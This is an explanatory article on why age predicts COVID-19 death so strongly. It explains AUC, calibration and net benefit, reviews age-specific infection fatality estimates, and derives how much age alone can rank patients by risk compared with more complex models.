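# Age as the dominant predictor of COVID-19 mortality, and how simple risk models compare with machine learning

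## What the models predict and how they are scored

Most people who die of COVID-19 are old, and the risk of death rises so steeply with age that a doctor can make a fair guess at who is in danger from age alone. Researchers have nonetheless built many prediction models, which are equations or computer programs that take facts about a person and return a probability of death or severe illness. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report more than 600 prognostic models for COVID-19 in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*. Some need only a few bedside measurements, while others need dozens of diagnoses and blood results. An age-only model is so easy to use that it is the natural baseline for the rest. The practical question is when a complex model improves on age enough to change a decision, such as who gets a scarce drug or who can safely go home.

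### Three groups, three different risks

Some researchers start from the whole population and predict who will die of COVID-19 within a set period, whether or not the person has caught the virus yet. That risk is a product:

P(dies of COVID-19) = P(catches the virus) × P(dies, once infected)

*Comparison of methods for predicting COVID-19-related death in the general population* (Williamson, Tazare and colleagues, 2022) used the records of nearly 12 million English adults, of whom 7,999, or about 7 in every 10,000, died of COVID-19 in the 100 days from 1 March 2020. QCOVID, a tool which the Chief Medical Officer for England commissioned, predicts a similar outcome. According to *Common protocol for validation of the QCOVID algorithm*, it uses 40 inputs to estimate the probability that a person will catch the virus and then die of it over a 90-day period.

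Other researchers study people who are already infected, which leaves only the second factor, the risk of death once infected. The average of that risk over everyone infected, diagnosed or not, is the infection fatality rate (IFR). Researchers can rarely identify everyone infected, so they study people who tested positive. The share of those people who die, the case fatality rate, depends on how widely a country tests. Hippisley-Cox, Khunti and colleagues (2023), in *Risk prediction of covid-19 related death or hospital admission in adults*, followed 1.3 million English adults who tested positive between December 2021 and March 2022, when the omicron variant dominated. About 0.3% died.

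Hospital doctors have a narrower task still, which is to predict which of the patients already admitted will die. In *Risk stratification of patients admitted to hospital with covid-19*, Knight, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied 35,463 people admitted to British hospitals between February and May 2020, of whom 32.2% died in hospital.

These death rates come from different waves and levels of vaccination, so differences in who is in each group only partly explain the gaps between them. Who is in the group still matters a good deal when interpreting the evidence. Crowded housing raises the chance of infection, so it can predict death in the whole population without making anyone frailer once infected. A low oxygen reading is among the most useful predictors for patients arriving at hospital, but it isn't available for healthy people at home.

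### Ranking people: the AUC

Researchers most often report the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of all possible pairs of one person who died and one who survived in which the model gave the higher risk to the person who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For models that predict the time until death, statisticians use the closely related C-statistic, which is interpreted the same way.

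Suppose six patients arrive at a hospital, aged 41, 52, 66, 74, 78 and 85, and the 74-year-old and the 85-year-old die. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives eight pairs. An age-only model ranks the 85-year-old's risk above that of all four survivors, and the 74-year-old's above that of three. It wrongly ranks the 78-year-old, who survived, above the 74-year-old. The model ranks seven of the eight pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.875.

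The AUC also depends on which patients are included, even when the model stays the same. Among the three patients over 70, there are only two pairs, and the model ranks one of them correctly, so its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance. Adding twenty 25-year-olds who all survive to the original six patients gives 48 pairs with still only one mistake, so the AUC is 0.98. The AUC rises because the young patients add pairs that are easy to rank.

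The same pattern appears in real data. Williamson and colleagues' main model had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94 among all adults, but in the first test window its AUC was only 0.77 among women aged 80 and over and 0.65 among men of that age. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016), in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, describe an analysis of a heart disease model across many studies. The C-statistic was about 0.05 higher for each extra five years in the standard deviation of age, a measure of how spread out the ages are.

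The C-statistic of 0.97 that Hippisley-Cox and colleagues report for men with a positive test does not mean that their model is better than that of Knight and colleagues, who report an AUC of 0.77 for later hospital patients. In the first group, the average age was 42 among people with a positive test and 81 among those who died. Most formulas that include age would distinguish the people who died from the rest fairly well.

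Restricting a study to hospital patients removes many of the pairs that are easy to rank. A 30-year-old who needs a hospital bed is presumably much sicker than most infected 30-year-olds, and age cannot reflect that. A narrower range of ages is not the whole explanation, because among English adults with omicron, ages varied more in those admitted to hospital (a standard deviation of 22 years) than in all those infected (16 years). Comparing two models by their AUCs is fair only if both models ranked the same people.

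### Calibration: whether 10% means 10%

The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients by risk. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) illustrates this with a prostate cancer model. Dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4%.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 people a 10% risk of death, about 100 of them will die. To check calibration, researchers usually group people by predicted risk, often into ten equal groups, and compare each group's average prediction with the share who died. A cruder check makes the same comparison across everyone at once. Williamson and colleagues used both checks on three 28-day periods in the spring of 2020. Their models included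 one with an estimate of how common infection was at the time and one without.

| 28-day window | Deaths | Observed risk | Predicted, infection level ignored | AUC of that model | Predicted, infection level included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the period, few infections | 455 | 0.0038% | 0.0038% | 0.92 | 0.0044% |
| Height of the wave | 4,471 | 0.0374% | 0.0038% | 0.93 | 0.0354% |
| Last 28 days | 1,246 | 0.0104% | 0.0037% | 0.94 | 0.0128% |

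At the height of the wave, people died at ten times the rate the first model predicted, yet its AUC rose slightly. The model could hardly have predicted the increase in deaths, since none of its inputs changed as the epidemic grew. It ranked the same people as most at risk throughout, while the actual risk at each rank changed tenfold.

A badly calibrated model can do harm even when it ranks people well. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, which other researchers tested on 2 million British patients. The first had an AUC of 0.771 and the second 0.776. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more, the first model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the second would select 206 because it overestimated the risk.

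Researchers often don't report calibration. Riley and colleagues cite a review of 78 studies that tested existing models on new patients, of which 68% did not report it. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in heart surgery, studies of machine-learning models still omit calibration more often than any other measure. Poor calibration is easier to correct than poor ranking. With enough local data, a researcher can shift the overall level of the predictions up or down without changing how they rank patients.

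### Net benefit: whether the decisions improve

Neither measure settles whether a doctor should use a model. For that, researchers fix a risk p at which they would just be willing to act, count what would happen if doctors acted on everyone at or above it, and calculate the net benefit:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients, TP (true positives) is the number the model flags who have the outcome, and FP (false positives) is the number it flags who do not. The last term is the weight of a false positive relative to a true positive. A doctor who starts treatment at a risk of 10% will accept nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each unnecessary treatment counts one-ninth as much as a necessary one (0.1/0.9).

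The value of p depends on the benefits and harms of treatment, not on the model. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of people who take it. At a heart attack risk of 10%, the drug prevents as much harm as it causes, so p is 10%. If it lowered the risk by a fifth, p would be 5%.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, supply real counts to work through. Their example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant, in 894 women of whom 434 had cancer. At a threshold of 10% the model flagged 578 women for more extensive surgery, 414 with cancer and 164 without:

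414/894 − (164/894) × 0.1/0.9 = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443

ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in these 894 women. Its net benefit of 0.443 is equivalent to finding 44 cancers per 100 women with no needless surgery. Operating extensively on all 894 would score 434/894 − (460/894) × 0.1/0.9, or 0.428, and operating on none would score zero. The gain over treating everyone is 0.014, which is about 1.4 extra cancers found per 100 women or, equivalently, about 13 needless operations avoided per 100. The gain is modest because nearly half of the women had cancer, so treating everyone already did fairly well at a threshold of 10%.

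For COVID-19, a complex model often has to improve on treating patients by age, so its net benefit should be compared with that of an age-only model in the same patients and at the same threshold probability p. *Systematic evaluation and external validation of 22 prognostic models among hospitalised adults* (Gupta, Marks and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison in a London hospital. In classical decision theory any gain in net benefit is worth having, as Vickers and colleagues note, but the theory leaves out the time and effort of collecting the inputs. A model that uses blood tests the hospital already does can therefore be worth using for a smaller gain than one that needs a CT scan.

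### Two kinds of complexity

People call a model complex because it contains more information about the patient or because it uses a more flexible algorithm, one that can fit patterns nobody specified in advance. The two are largely independent. The fullest model of Williamson and colleagues was a conventional regression, but it had 36 predictors and let the effect of each vary with age and sex. A researcher could also train a neural network on age and sex alone.

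Logistic regression, the conventional tool, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant and converts the sum into a probability. With age as the only input and r as the risk of death, the equation is ln(r/(1 − r)) = a + b × age, so each additional year multiplies the odds of death by the same factor. Many of the studies of large populations use Cox regression, which uses a similar weighted sum to model the time until death.

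A points score is usually a regression with its weights rounded for use at the bedside. For their 4C Mortality Score, Knight and colleagues divided measurements such as breathing rate into bands, fitted a logistic regression and rescaled its weights into points. The score uses eight inputs and ranges from 0 to 21. When they tested it on later patients, 1% of those with 3 points or fewer died, compared with 62% of those with 15 or more.

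Boosted trees add up the predictions of hundreds of small decision trees. Each tree sorts patients through a series of yes-or-no splits (over 70 or not, then low oxygen or not). The trees are built one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The combined model can capture thresholds and combinations of factors that no one specified in advance.

A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple units. Each unit applies a curved function to a weighted sum of its inputs, and the final unit outputs the predicted risk. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, and there may be thousands of them or many more. Neural networks can work directly on images such as chest scans.

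Models often add inputs and a more complex algorithm at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which one affected the results. Knight and colleagues also trained boosted trees to test how well any method could do on their data. The trees used more variables than the eight in the score. They took each major comorbidity (a disease the patient already had) as a separate input, while the score includes only the number of comorbidities. If the trees had the higher AUC, the cause could be the extra inputs, the algorithm, or the precision the score lost when its makers cut the measurements into bands.

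### Overfitting and validation

Using many inputs or a very flexible algorithm can cause overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in one set of patients as well as patterns that hold for others. For example, if the few young people who died in a small hospital all happened to arrive on a Tuesday, a sufficiently flexible model will treat Tuesday as a risk factor. The problem is worst when the data include few deaths. On new patients, an overfitted model ranks risk less accurately, and its predictions are too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk.

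Collins and colleagues used data from a trial of 20,207 injured patients to show how much a model's AUC can be inflated by scoring it on the patients used to build it. They drew samples of 200 to 10,000 patients, 500 at each size, and fitted an ordinary logistic regression with 14 inputs, of which four were real predictors, including age and blood pressure, and ten were random noise. With all the data, the AUC was 0.815. In the small samples, when they scored each model on the same patients they had used to build it, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1 and was on average much too high.

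The first check on a model is internal validation, which tests the modeling procedure on people from the same source as the original data. In cross-validation, for example, researchers divide the patients into ten parts, build the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. A single random split into a training set and a test set is common, but Collins and colleagues advise against it in most cases because it leaves fewer patients for building the model and often too few for testing it.

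External validation means testing the finished model on patients from another place or time. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) distinguishes it from internal validation, which assesses reproducibility and overfitting, whereas external validation assesses whether the model works in other settings. The 4C score passed a fairly easy external test on 22,361 patients admitted to the same group of hospitals in the following weeks. Its AUC was 0.77, against 0.79 in the original patients, and it remained well calibrated.

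One such test does not show how well a model will perform at every hospital. Riley and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg that its developers checked in 12 studies. The ratio of predicted to actual cases averaged 1.02, close to perfect, but the range they expected for a new population was 0.38 to 2.72. The model might therefore predict well under half the true number of cases in one place and nearly three times the true number in another. There was more reason to expect such variation with COVID-19 than with most diseases, because treatments and the strain on hospitals were changing from month to month.

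## Deaths per infection at each age

The IFR is a better measure than the case fatality rate of how steeply the risk of death rises with age, because it does not depend on who got a test. Levin, Hanage and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the age specificity of infection fatality rates for COVID-19*, report that about 1.6 million of New York City's 8 million residents caught the virus in the spring of 2020. Only 220,000 of them became reported cases, and 17,000 people died. The deaths amounted to about 8% of reported cases but only about 1% of infections.

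Death rates among diagnosed cases overstate deaths per infection and understate the effect of age. Young adults often have mild infections that nobody diagnoses, so those who test positive are sicker than most infected people their age. The case fatality rate was about 15 times the IFR among people aged 30 to 49, but about 5 times the IFR among people in their seventies.

### How researchers estimate an IFR

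To count infections, researchers take blood from a sample of the population and test it for antibodies, which more than 95% of people with symptoms have within about 19 days of falling ill. They correct the share of positive results for the test's error rates. Death records supply the rest:

IFR at a given age = deaths at that age ÷ (people of that age × share infected)

The counts of deaths and infections have to refer to the same infections. Death follows the first symptoms by about two weeks on average, and it takes roughly another week for a death to reach the official total. Levin and colleagues therefore used the deaths reported by four weeks after the midpoint of each survey. For New York, that was 28,663 deaths, compared with 20,212 at the midpoint, so ignoring the lag would have missed about 30% of the deaths. They left out places where the death toll more than tripled in those four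 weeks, because no fixed lag can match deaths to infections in a fast-growing outbreak.

The estimated IFR comes out too low if the sample contains too many infected people. Blood donors in England had antibodies in 8.5% of samples at a time when a random survey found 5.4%, and using the donor figure would cut the estimated IFR by more than a third. Samples of volunteers have the same problem, because people who suspect they have had the virus are keen to find out. In a Luxembourg survey, 15 of the 35 people with antibodies had already tested positive or had been in contact with someone infected. False positives also lower the estimate. The raw results of Italy's national survey imply an IFR of 2.3%, and correcting for test errors raises it to 2.7%.

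Fading antibodies bias the IFR upward instead, because a survey done long after an outbreak misses people whose antibodies have fallen too low to detect. This probably matters little for surveys from 2020, since antibodies last at least three or four months in most people and nearly all of the surveys that Levin and colleagues used fell within that time.

Deaths are harder to count, especially among the very old. Early in the pandemic many people died without a test, often in care homes, and missing those deaths lowers the estimated IFR. Some researchers exclude care-home deaths and get markedly lower rates. Including them can make the IFR too high, because population surveys tend to miss care-home residents, so their deaths are counted but many of their infections are not. The IFR is therefore less certain for people over 80 than for people in middle age.

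### The curve in rich countries

Levin and colleagues screened 1,146 studies, read 113 in full and kept 27, which covered 34 locations in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Of the studies they rejected, 54 had no breakdown by age and 28 had tested unrepresentative groups such as blood donors. They fitted a regression to 28 of the locations and held back the other six to check it:

log10(IFR in %) = −3.27 + 0.0524 × age

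For a 65-year-old, the right-hand side is 0.136, and 10 to that power is 1.4, so the IFR is about 1.4%. The same calculation gives 0.002% at age 10, 0.01% at 25, 0.4% at 55, 4.6% at 75 and 15% at 85.

Multiplying the base-10 slope of 0.0524 by 2.303 converts it to the natural logarithms statisticians usually use, giving 0.1207 per year. Each year of age multiplies the risk by e^0.1207, or about 1.13, so the risk doubles every 0.693/0.1207 = 5.7 years. Ten years of age multiply it by 3.3, and the sixty years between 25 and 85 multiply it by about 1,400.

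The line held up well under testing. Separate slopes for people under 35, from 35 to 59 and over 60 were similar. Five of the countries, including Australia and South Korea, had counted infections by mass testing and contact tracing instead of antibody surveys. Their results fell along the same line, so fading antibodies cannot explain it. Places still varied around the line, with a variance of 0.071 on the log10 scale after accounting for sampling error. This means that an age group in a typical place had an IFR up to about 1.8 times higher or lower than predicted, roughly the difference made by five years of age.

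The overall IFR of a place depends on the ages of its residents and on which age groups catch the virus. It ranged from about 0.5% in Salt Lake City and Geneva to 2.7% in Italy. When Levin and colleagues predicted each place's overall IFR from its age structure and its infections at each age, the predictions accounted for 87% of the variation. That figure somewhat overstates the curve's accuracy, because it rests on only 16 places, most of which had also been used to fit the curve. The Brazilian city of Manaus, where nearly 90% of residents are under 50, provides a more independent check. The curve predicted an IFR of 0.22% there, and the observed figure was 0.2%, though it included only confirmed deaths.

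The age of the people infected can affect the IFR as much as the age of the population does. Levin and colleagues projected that if 20% of Americans caught the virus, evenly across ages, nearly 900,000 would die, an IFR of about 1.3%. If older people mostly avoided infection, they projected about 350,000 deaths from the same number of infections, an IFR of about 0.5%.

### Estimates for the rest of the world

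Ioannidis (2020), in *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data*, reported a much lower figure, a median IFR of 0.27% across 51 locations, or 0.23% after correcting for the types of antibody tested. Ioannidis did not adjust for the ages of the populations. A low median across many places, some with young populations, is compatible with IFR rising steeply with age, and on its own it gives little information about the risk at any given age.

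Megan O'Driscoll and colleagues compared the age pattern across richer and poorer countries in *Age-specific mortality and immunity patterns of SARS-CoV-2*, which *Nature* published online in November 2020. They found that IFRs below age 65 were very consistent from country to country, while those of older people differed widely. They attributed the differences to extra deaths in European nursing homes and, probably, to many uncounted deaths in South America. The data are therefore worst for the ages at which most deaths occur.

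In *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022), the COVID-19 Forecasting Team estimated deaths per infection at each age from 718 antibody surveys in 36 countries, all conducted before vaccines arrived there. The team first replaced reported deaths with an estimate of true COVID-19 deaths, based on how many more people died than usual. It also adjusted for how quickly each antibody test lost its ability to detect past infections, and let the age curve bend instead of assuming a straight line.

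| Age | Straight line, rich countries | Flexible curve, 36 countries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002% | 0.003% |
| 25 | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 55 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 65 | 1.4% | 1.7% |
| 75 | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| 85 | 15% | 13% |

The two agree closely for people in their sixties and seventies. At 25 the Forecasting Team's estimate is nearly three times higher, and at 85 it is a little lower, so its curve is flatter. Between 30 and 90 its slope is about 0.10 per year instead of 0.12, so the risk doubles every seven years. An 85-year-old's risk is about 440 times that of a 25-year-old, compared with about 1,400 times on the straight line. Part of the difference is probably because the Forecasting Team covered a wider range of countries and found that death rates after age 60 rose most steeply in high-income ones.

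The flexible curve also shows that risk falls during early childhood before it starts to rise, a pattern that a straight line cannot capture. The IFR is lowest at age 7, at 0.0023%. At age 1 it is 0.0054%, more than twice as high and about the same as at age 14 or 15. The estimate for toddlers is rough, with an uncertainty range of 0.0021% to 0.0114%, and only nine of the surveys had data specifically on children under five. *COVID-19 mortality rate in children is U-shaped* reports a similar pattern in death registrations from several countries, with newborns and infants typically dying at about the rate of 20-year-olds. All these risks are tiny next to those of old people, so the dip hardly affects how well age ranks people by risk across the whole population.

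Risk also fell during 2020, before vaccines. Across 190 countries and territories, the median overall IFR dropped by a third, from 0.466% in mid-April to 0.314% on 1 January 2021. Better hospital care is a plausible cause. Doctors began to give severely ill patients steroids such as dexamethasone, and learned when to use ventilators and when to lay patients face down. However, the team had built its model so that the IFR could fall or stay level but never rise. The decline was no smaller when the team dropped a further assumption about the speed of the fall. The team used one age curve for the whole period, so its results describe the level of risk in 2020 but cannot show whether the slope of the curve changed.

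Overall IFR varied more than 30-fold between countries, mostly because their populations differed in age. In July 2020 the estimate was 1.75% for Japan and 0.10% for Uganda. Adjusted to the world's age structure, the estimates were 0.54% and 0.35%. Age structure accounted for 74% of the variation among the 39 countries with survey data, somewhat less than in the rich places that Levin and colleagues studied. The remaining variation does not simply follow wealth. After adjustment for age, Peru had the highest IFR, followed by Portugal, Oman, Spain and Mexico, while most of sub-Saharan Africa and Asia had low IFRs.

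In parts of South Asia, Africa and the Middle East, deaths also shifted toward younger ages. The Forecasting Team gives three possible explanations but cannot choose between them: younger adults there may have more underlying disease, families may have sheltered old people at home, or many old people may have died without a diagnosis. Only the last would mean that the flatter curve results from missing data. Rich cities can have a flatter curve too. Rickards and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates*, estimated that 0.06% of infected New Yorkers aged 18 to 45 died, and 4.7% of those over 75. People under 65 had a higher IFR in New York than in most of the other populations they compared, and differences in IFR correlated with differences in income and inequality.

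### Compared with ordinary mortality

The risk of death from other causes also rises exponentially with age, so some of the COVID-19 curve may not be specific to the virus. Spiegelhalter (2020), in *Use of “normal” risk to improve understanding of dangers of covid-19*, compared the two risks in England and Wales. Between 7 March and 26 June 2020, 49,607 people died with COVID-19 on their death certificate, including three of the more than 7 million children aged 5 to 14 and 1 in 49 people over 90. The COVID-19 death rate rose 12.8% with each year of age and doubled every 5.75 years, in close agreement with Levin and colleagues. In normal times, the annual risk of death from age 35 rises about 10% with each year of age and doubles every seven years. Men died of COVID-19 at 1.7 times the rate of women of the same age, roughly the effect of being four and a half years older.

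Those are deaths among the whole population, infected or not. The MRC Biostatistics Unit's July 2020 estimates of the British infection fatality rate also rose 12.8% per year of age. If both slopes are right, adults of different ages were about equally likely to catch the virus that spring, and nearly all of the age gradient came from differences in the risk of dying once infected.

Spiegelhalter's rule of thumb was that catching COVID-19 added about a year's worth of normal risk of death, a little more for people over 55 and less for younger people. This risk comes on top of the normal one, though some people took the rule to mean that the virus added no risk, since they would have faced a year's risk anyway. If each risk is p and the two are independent, the chance of dying within the year is 2p − p², which is nearly double p when p is small. For a frail person with a 60% normal risk, it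 is 84%.

More recent American figures show that the two curves cross. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives 2025 death rates from all causes for the same age groups that Levin and colleagues used for their IFRs.

| Age | Died if infected, 2020 estimate | Died of any cause in the US, 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–44 | 0.068% | 0.204% | 0.3 |
| 45–54 | 0.23% | 0.381% | 0.6 |
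| 55–64 | 0.75% | 0.844% | 0.9 |
| 65–74 | 2.5% | 1.743% | 1.4 |
| 75–84 | 8.5% | 4.087% | 2.1 |
| 85 and over | 28.3% | 12.788% | 2.2 |

People aged 75–84 are 20 times as likely to die of any cause as people aged 35–44, and 125 times as likely to die after a COVID-19 infection. For someone with no immunity, an infection in 2020 carried about the same risk of death as four months of ordinary life today at age 40, and about two years at age 80.

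*Factors associated with deaths due to COVID-19 versus other causes* (Bhaskaran, Bacon and colleagues, 2021) compares the two kinds of death using the records of 17.5 million English adults. Between February and early November 2020, 17,063 of them died of COVID-19 and 134,316 of other causes. The odds of dying of COVID-19 were 40.7 times as high at 80 and over as at 50 to 59, and the odds of dying of other causes were 29.6 times as high. Most other risk factors were also associated with both kinds of death in the same direction, and the researchers concluded that COVID-19 largely multiplies people's existing risks. Ethnicity was the clearest exception. Black and South Asian adults had more than twice the odds of white adults of dying of COVID-19, but lower odds of dying of other causes. Higher infection rates could explain some of their excess COVID-19 deaths, because the study counted deaths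 in the whole population, not only among infected people.

Risk varies considerably among people of the same age. Much of the risk at any age falls on people who are already chronically ill, as Spiegelhalter points out, so a typical healthy 70-year-old faces a much lower risk than the average for that age.

### Possible biological reasons

Researchers have not settled why old people are so much more vulnerable. The Forecasting Team lists as possible reasons the aging of the immune system, damage to the lining of blood vessels, changes in blood clotting, and a greater number of other diseases. *Comparing the age and sex trajectories of SARS-CoV-2 morbidity and mortality* supplies some evidence for immune aging. Children's risk relative to that of 60-year-olds is lower for newly emerged coronaviruses than for influenza or the older coronaviruses that cause colds. Risk from the new coronaviruses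 also starts to climb earlier, around puberty, about when the immune system begins its slow decline. Risk from viruses that have circulated for generations follows immune aging less closely.

Abel and Casanova (2024), in *Human determinants of age-dependent patterns of death from infection*, propose that different immune defects matter at different ages. Rare inherited defects tend to become apparent during a child's first infections. Later in life, some people develop antibodies that attack parts of their own immune system and have similar effects. In COVID-19, the main suspected antibodies are those against type I interferons, the signaling proteins that cells release to slow a virus early in infection. These antibodies become more common in old age, and a person who has them may feel well until a new virus infects them. In this account, immunity from earlier infections also affects how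 the risk of death varies with age, so the 2020 curve need not be permanent.

### Vaccination, earlier infection and Omicron

Since 2021 nearly everyone has gained some immunity, and the Omicron variants have replaced the original virus. The clearest figures by age come from hospitals. *The impact of age, sex, and comorbidities on COVID-19 mortality* uses LEOSS, a European registry of COVID-19 patients. After adjustment for other differences between patients, 41.4% of patients over 85 infected with the original virus died, compared with 16.0% in the Omicron period. Among patients aged 26 to 35, the share fell from 2% to 0.5%.

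The gap in death rates between old and young shrank from about 39 percentage points to about 16, but the ratio did not shrink. Patients over 85 were about 21 times as likely to die as the youngest group at first and about 32 times as likely under Omicron, though the second ratio is uncertain because few young patients died. An earlier analysis of the registry, *The influence of comorbidity, age, sex, and immunosuppression on COVID-19 mortality*, adjusted for vaccination and put the Omicron death rates at 23% and 1%, a ratio close to the original one. In both analyses, risk fell a long way, but its slope with age on the log scale stayed about as steep. An age formula from 2020 would therefore still rank these patients well in 2022 but greatly overstate their risk.

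It is hard to say how much of the fall vaccines caused. In the earlier analysis, the risk for patients over 85 nearly halved even after adjusting for vaccination, so earlier infections, better treatment and the variant itself probably all contributed. These figures are also deaths per hospital admission, and hospitals may have admitted different kinds of patients in 2022 than in 2020. In the English cohort of Hippisley-Cox and colleagues, people who died were much older than people who tested positive, which suggests that the age gradient outside hospital was still large under Omicron.

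COVID-19 has since become a much smaller cause of death, and in 2024 it dropped out of the ten leading causes in the United States (Kekatos and Gupta, 2025, *CDC finds 4% drop in US death rate in 2024*). The overall American death rate for 2025 was the lowest on record, and it fell in every age group. However, Ahmad and colleagues give rates by age only for all causes together, so we can't tell from them how steeply COVID-19 deaths now rise with age. Measuring the IFR by the methods of 2020 has also become harder. Most people now have antibodies from vaccines, infection or both, and many have been infected several times, so researchers can no longer count each positive blood test as one infection and match it to deaths.

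## Why a steep age curve is hard to improve on

The risk of death from COVID-19 doubles with about every six years of age. This separates old from young so sharply that other facts about patients help little in ranking them by risk. How much they help depends on how steep the age curve is and how widely ages vary among those patients.

### From the age curve to the AUC

Suppose that the ages in a group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the risk of death at age x is small and grows in proportion to exp(βx). The number of deaths at each age is the number of people of that age times their risk:

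deaths at age x ∝ exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²) × exp(βx)

Completing the square turns the right-hand side into a bell curve of the same width, centered further up:

deaths at age x ∝ exp(−(x − μ − βσ²)²/2σ²)

The people who die are therefore βσ² years older on average than the group they come from. Since few people die, the survivors have almost the same ages as the whole group. Now draw one person at random from the dead and one from the survivors. The gap between their ages also follows a bell curve, with mean βσ² and standard deviation σ√2, because the variances of two independent draws add up. The AUC of an age-only model is the chance that this gap is positive:

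AUC = Φ(βσ²/(σ√2)) = Φ(βσ/√2)

Φ(z), the normal cumulative distribution function, is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.98.

For the original virus, Levin and colleagues estimated a slope β of about 0.12 per year of age, and the COVID-19 Forecasting Team estimated a flatter slope of about 0.10. With σ = 18 years, roughly the spread of ages among all adults, Levin's slope gives 0.12 × 18/√2 = 1.53, and Φ(1.53) is 0.94.

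| Group | σ (years) | Extra age of the dead, β = 0.12 (years) | AUC, β = 0.12 | AUC, β = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 18 | 39 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| A 28-year span, such as 60 to 88 | 8 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A 14-year span | 4 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

Two randomly chosen adults differ in age by about 20 years on average, which at the steeper slope means an 11-fold difference in risk. In the group with the narrowest age range, the average difference is four or five years, and the older person has only about 1.7 times the risk of the younger. The same curve therefore predicts deaths very well across a whole country but poorly among people of similar age, even though the virus is the same.

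The product βσ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of risk, so the formula also works for a model with many inputs, using the spread of its predicted log risks instead of the spread of ages. *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* uses the formula in reverse to calculate from a published AUC how widely risk must vary between people.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula is an approximation, and high risks are the first thing to strain it. A curve that gives an IFR of 15% at age 85 and keeps climbing at 12% a year would pass 100% at about age 101. Logistic regression avoids this by making the log-odds rise in a straight line instead. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived the same formula for that case. It holds exactly, whatever share of patients die, if the ages of the dead and of the survivors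 both follow bell curves of equal width. When the widths differ, a more general version uses the two means and the two standard deviations:

AUC = Φ((mean age of the dead − mean age of survivors)/√(σ_dead² + σ_surv²))

In simulated data, both versions closely matched the true AUC until that AUC reached 0.8 to 0.9. Austin and Steyerberg also tested them on data from 9,298 Canadians admitted to hospital with heart attacks, where age alone predicted death within 30 days with an AUC of 0.759. The general version gave 0.760 and the slope version gave 0.790.

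The formula's errors are larger when the age range ends abruptly. If ages were spread evenly from 20 to 90, with nobody older, σ would be 20 years and the formula would give an AUC of 0.96. It would also put the average age at death at 104. An exact calculation with the same slope gives 0.88, because it allows no deaths above 90. Real populations thin out gradually at the oldest ages, so the error is smaller, but the 0.94 for all adults is probably slightly too high. For a ten-year age band, both calculations give 0.60.

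The third complication is that, in a whole population, β also reflects how the chance of infection varies with age. If older people shelter and the chance of infection therefore falls by 2% with each year of age, the slope drops from 0.12 to 0.10 and the AUC among all adults from 0.94 to 0.90, even though the virus is just as dangerous to anyone who catches it.

### A check on hospital patients

*Can predicting COVID-19 mortality in a European cohort* (Chatterjee, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives enough detail to test the reasoning on real patients, 2,337 people in Dutch hospitals in the first half of 2020. The median age was 77 among those who died and 65 among those who survived. The middle half of the dead were aged 70 to 83, and the middle half of the survivors 55 to 75. In a bell curve the middle half spans 1.35 standard deviations, so the standard deviations were about 9.6 and 14.8 years:

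AUC = Φ((77 − 65)/√(9.6² + 14.8²)) = Φ(0.68) = 0.75

The AUC that Chatterjee and colleagues report for age is 0.74.

These patients' ages had a standard deviation of 14.4 years, not much less than in the general adult population. With a slope of 0.12, the formula would give an AUC of about 0.89. The lower AUC must therefore come mainly from a flatter slope. The figures above imply a β of about 0.08, so the odds of death doubled every nine years instead of every six. Hospital admission probably explains the flatter slope, since the young people whom doctors admit are much sicker than others their age.

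### What a second predictor can add

In the two-bell-curve picture, the formula can be written as AUC = Φ(d/√2), where d is the standardized difference, the gap between the average of the dead and the average of the survivors measured in standard deviations. If two predictors are independent of each other within each group, the best weighted sum of them has

d = √(d₁² + d₂²)

d₁ and d₂ combine as in Pythagoras' theorem, so the smaller one adds little. An AUC of 0.74 for age corresponds to d₁ = 0.91. The strongest single comorbidity in the Dutch data was chronic heart disease, with an AUC of 0.59, or d₂ = 0.32. Together they give √(0.83 + 0.10) = 0.965 and an AUC of 0.75.

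The gain shrinks further as age gets better at ranking people by risk. The next table shows the gain from adding an independent factor to age in the same three groups, first one as strong as heart disease and then a much stronger one.

| σ of age (years) | Age alone | Age plus a factor with AUC 0.59 | Age plus a factor with AUC 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.937 | 0.939 | 0.947 |
| 8 | 0.751 | 0.763 | 0.805 |
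| 4 | 0.633 | 0.659 | 0.734 |

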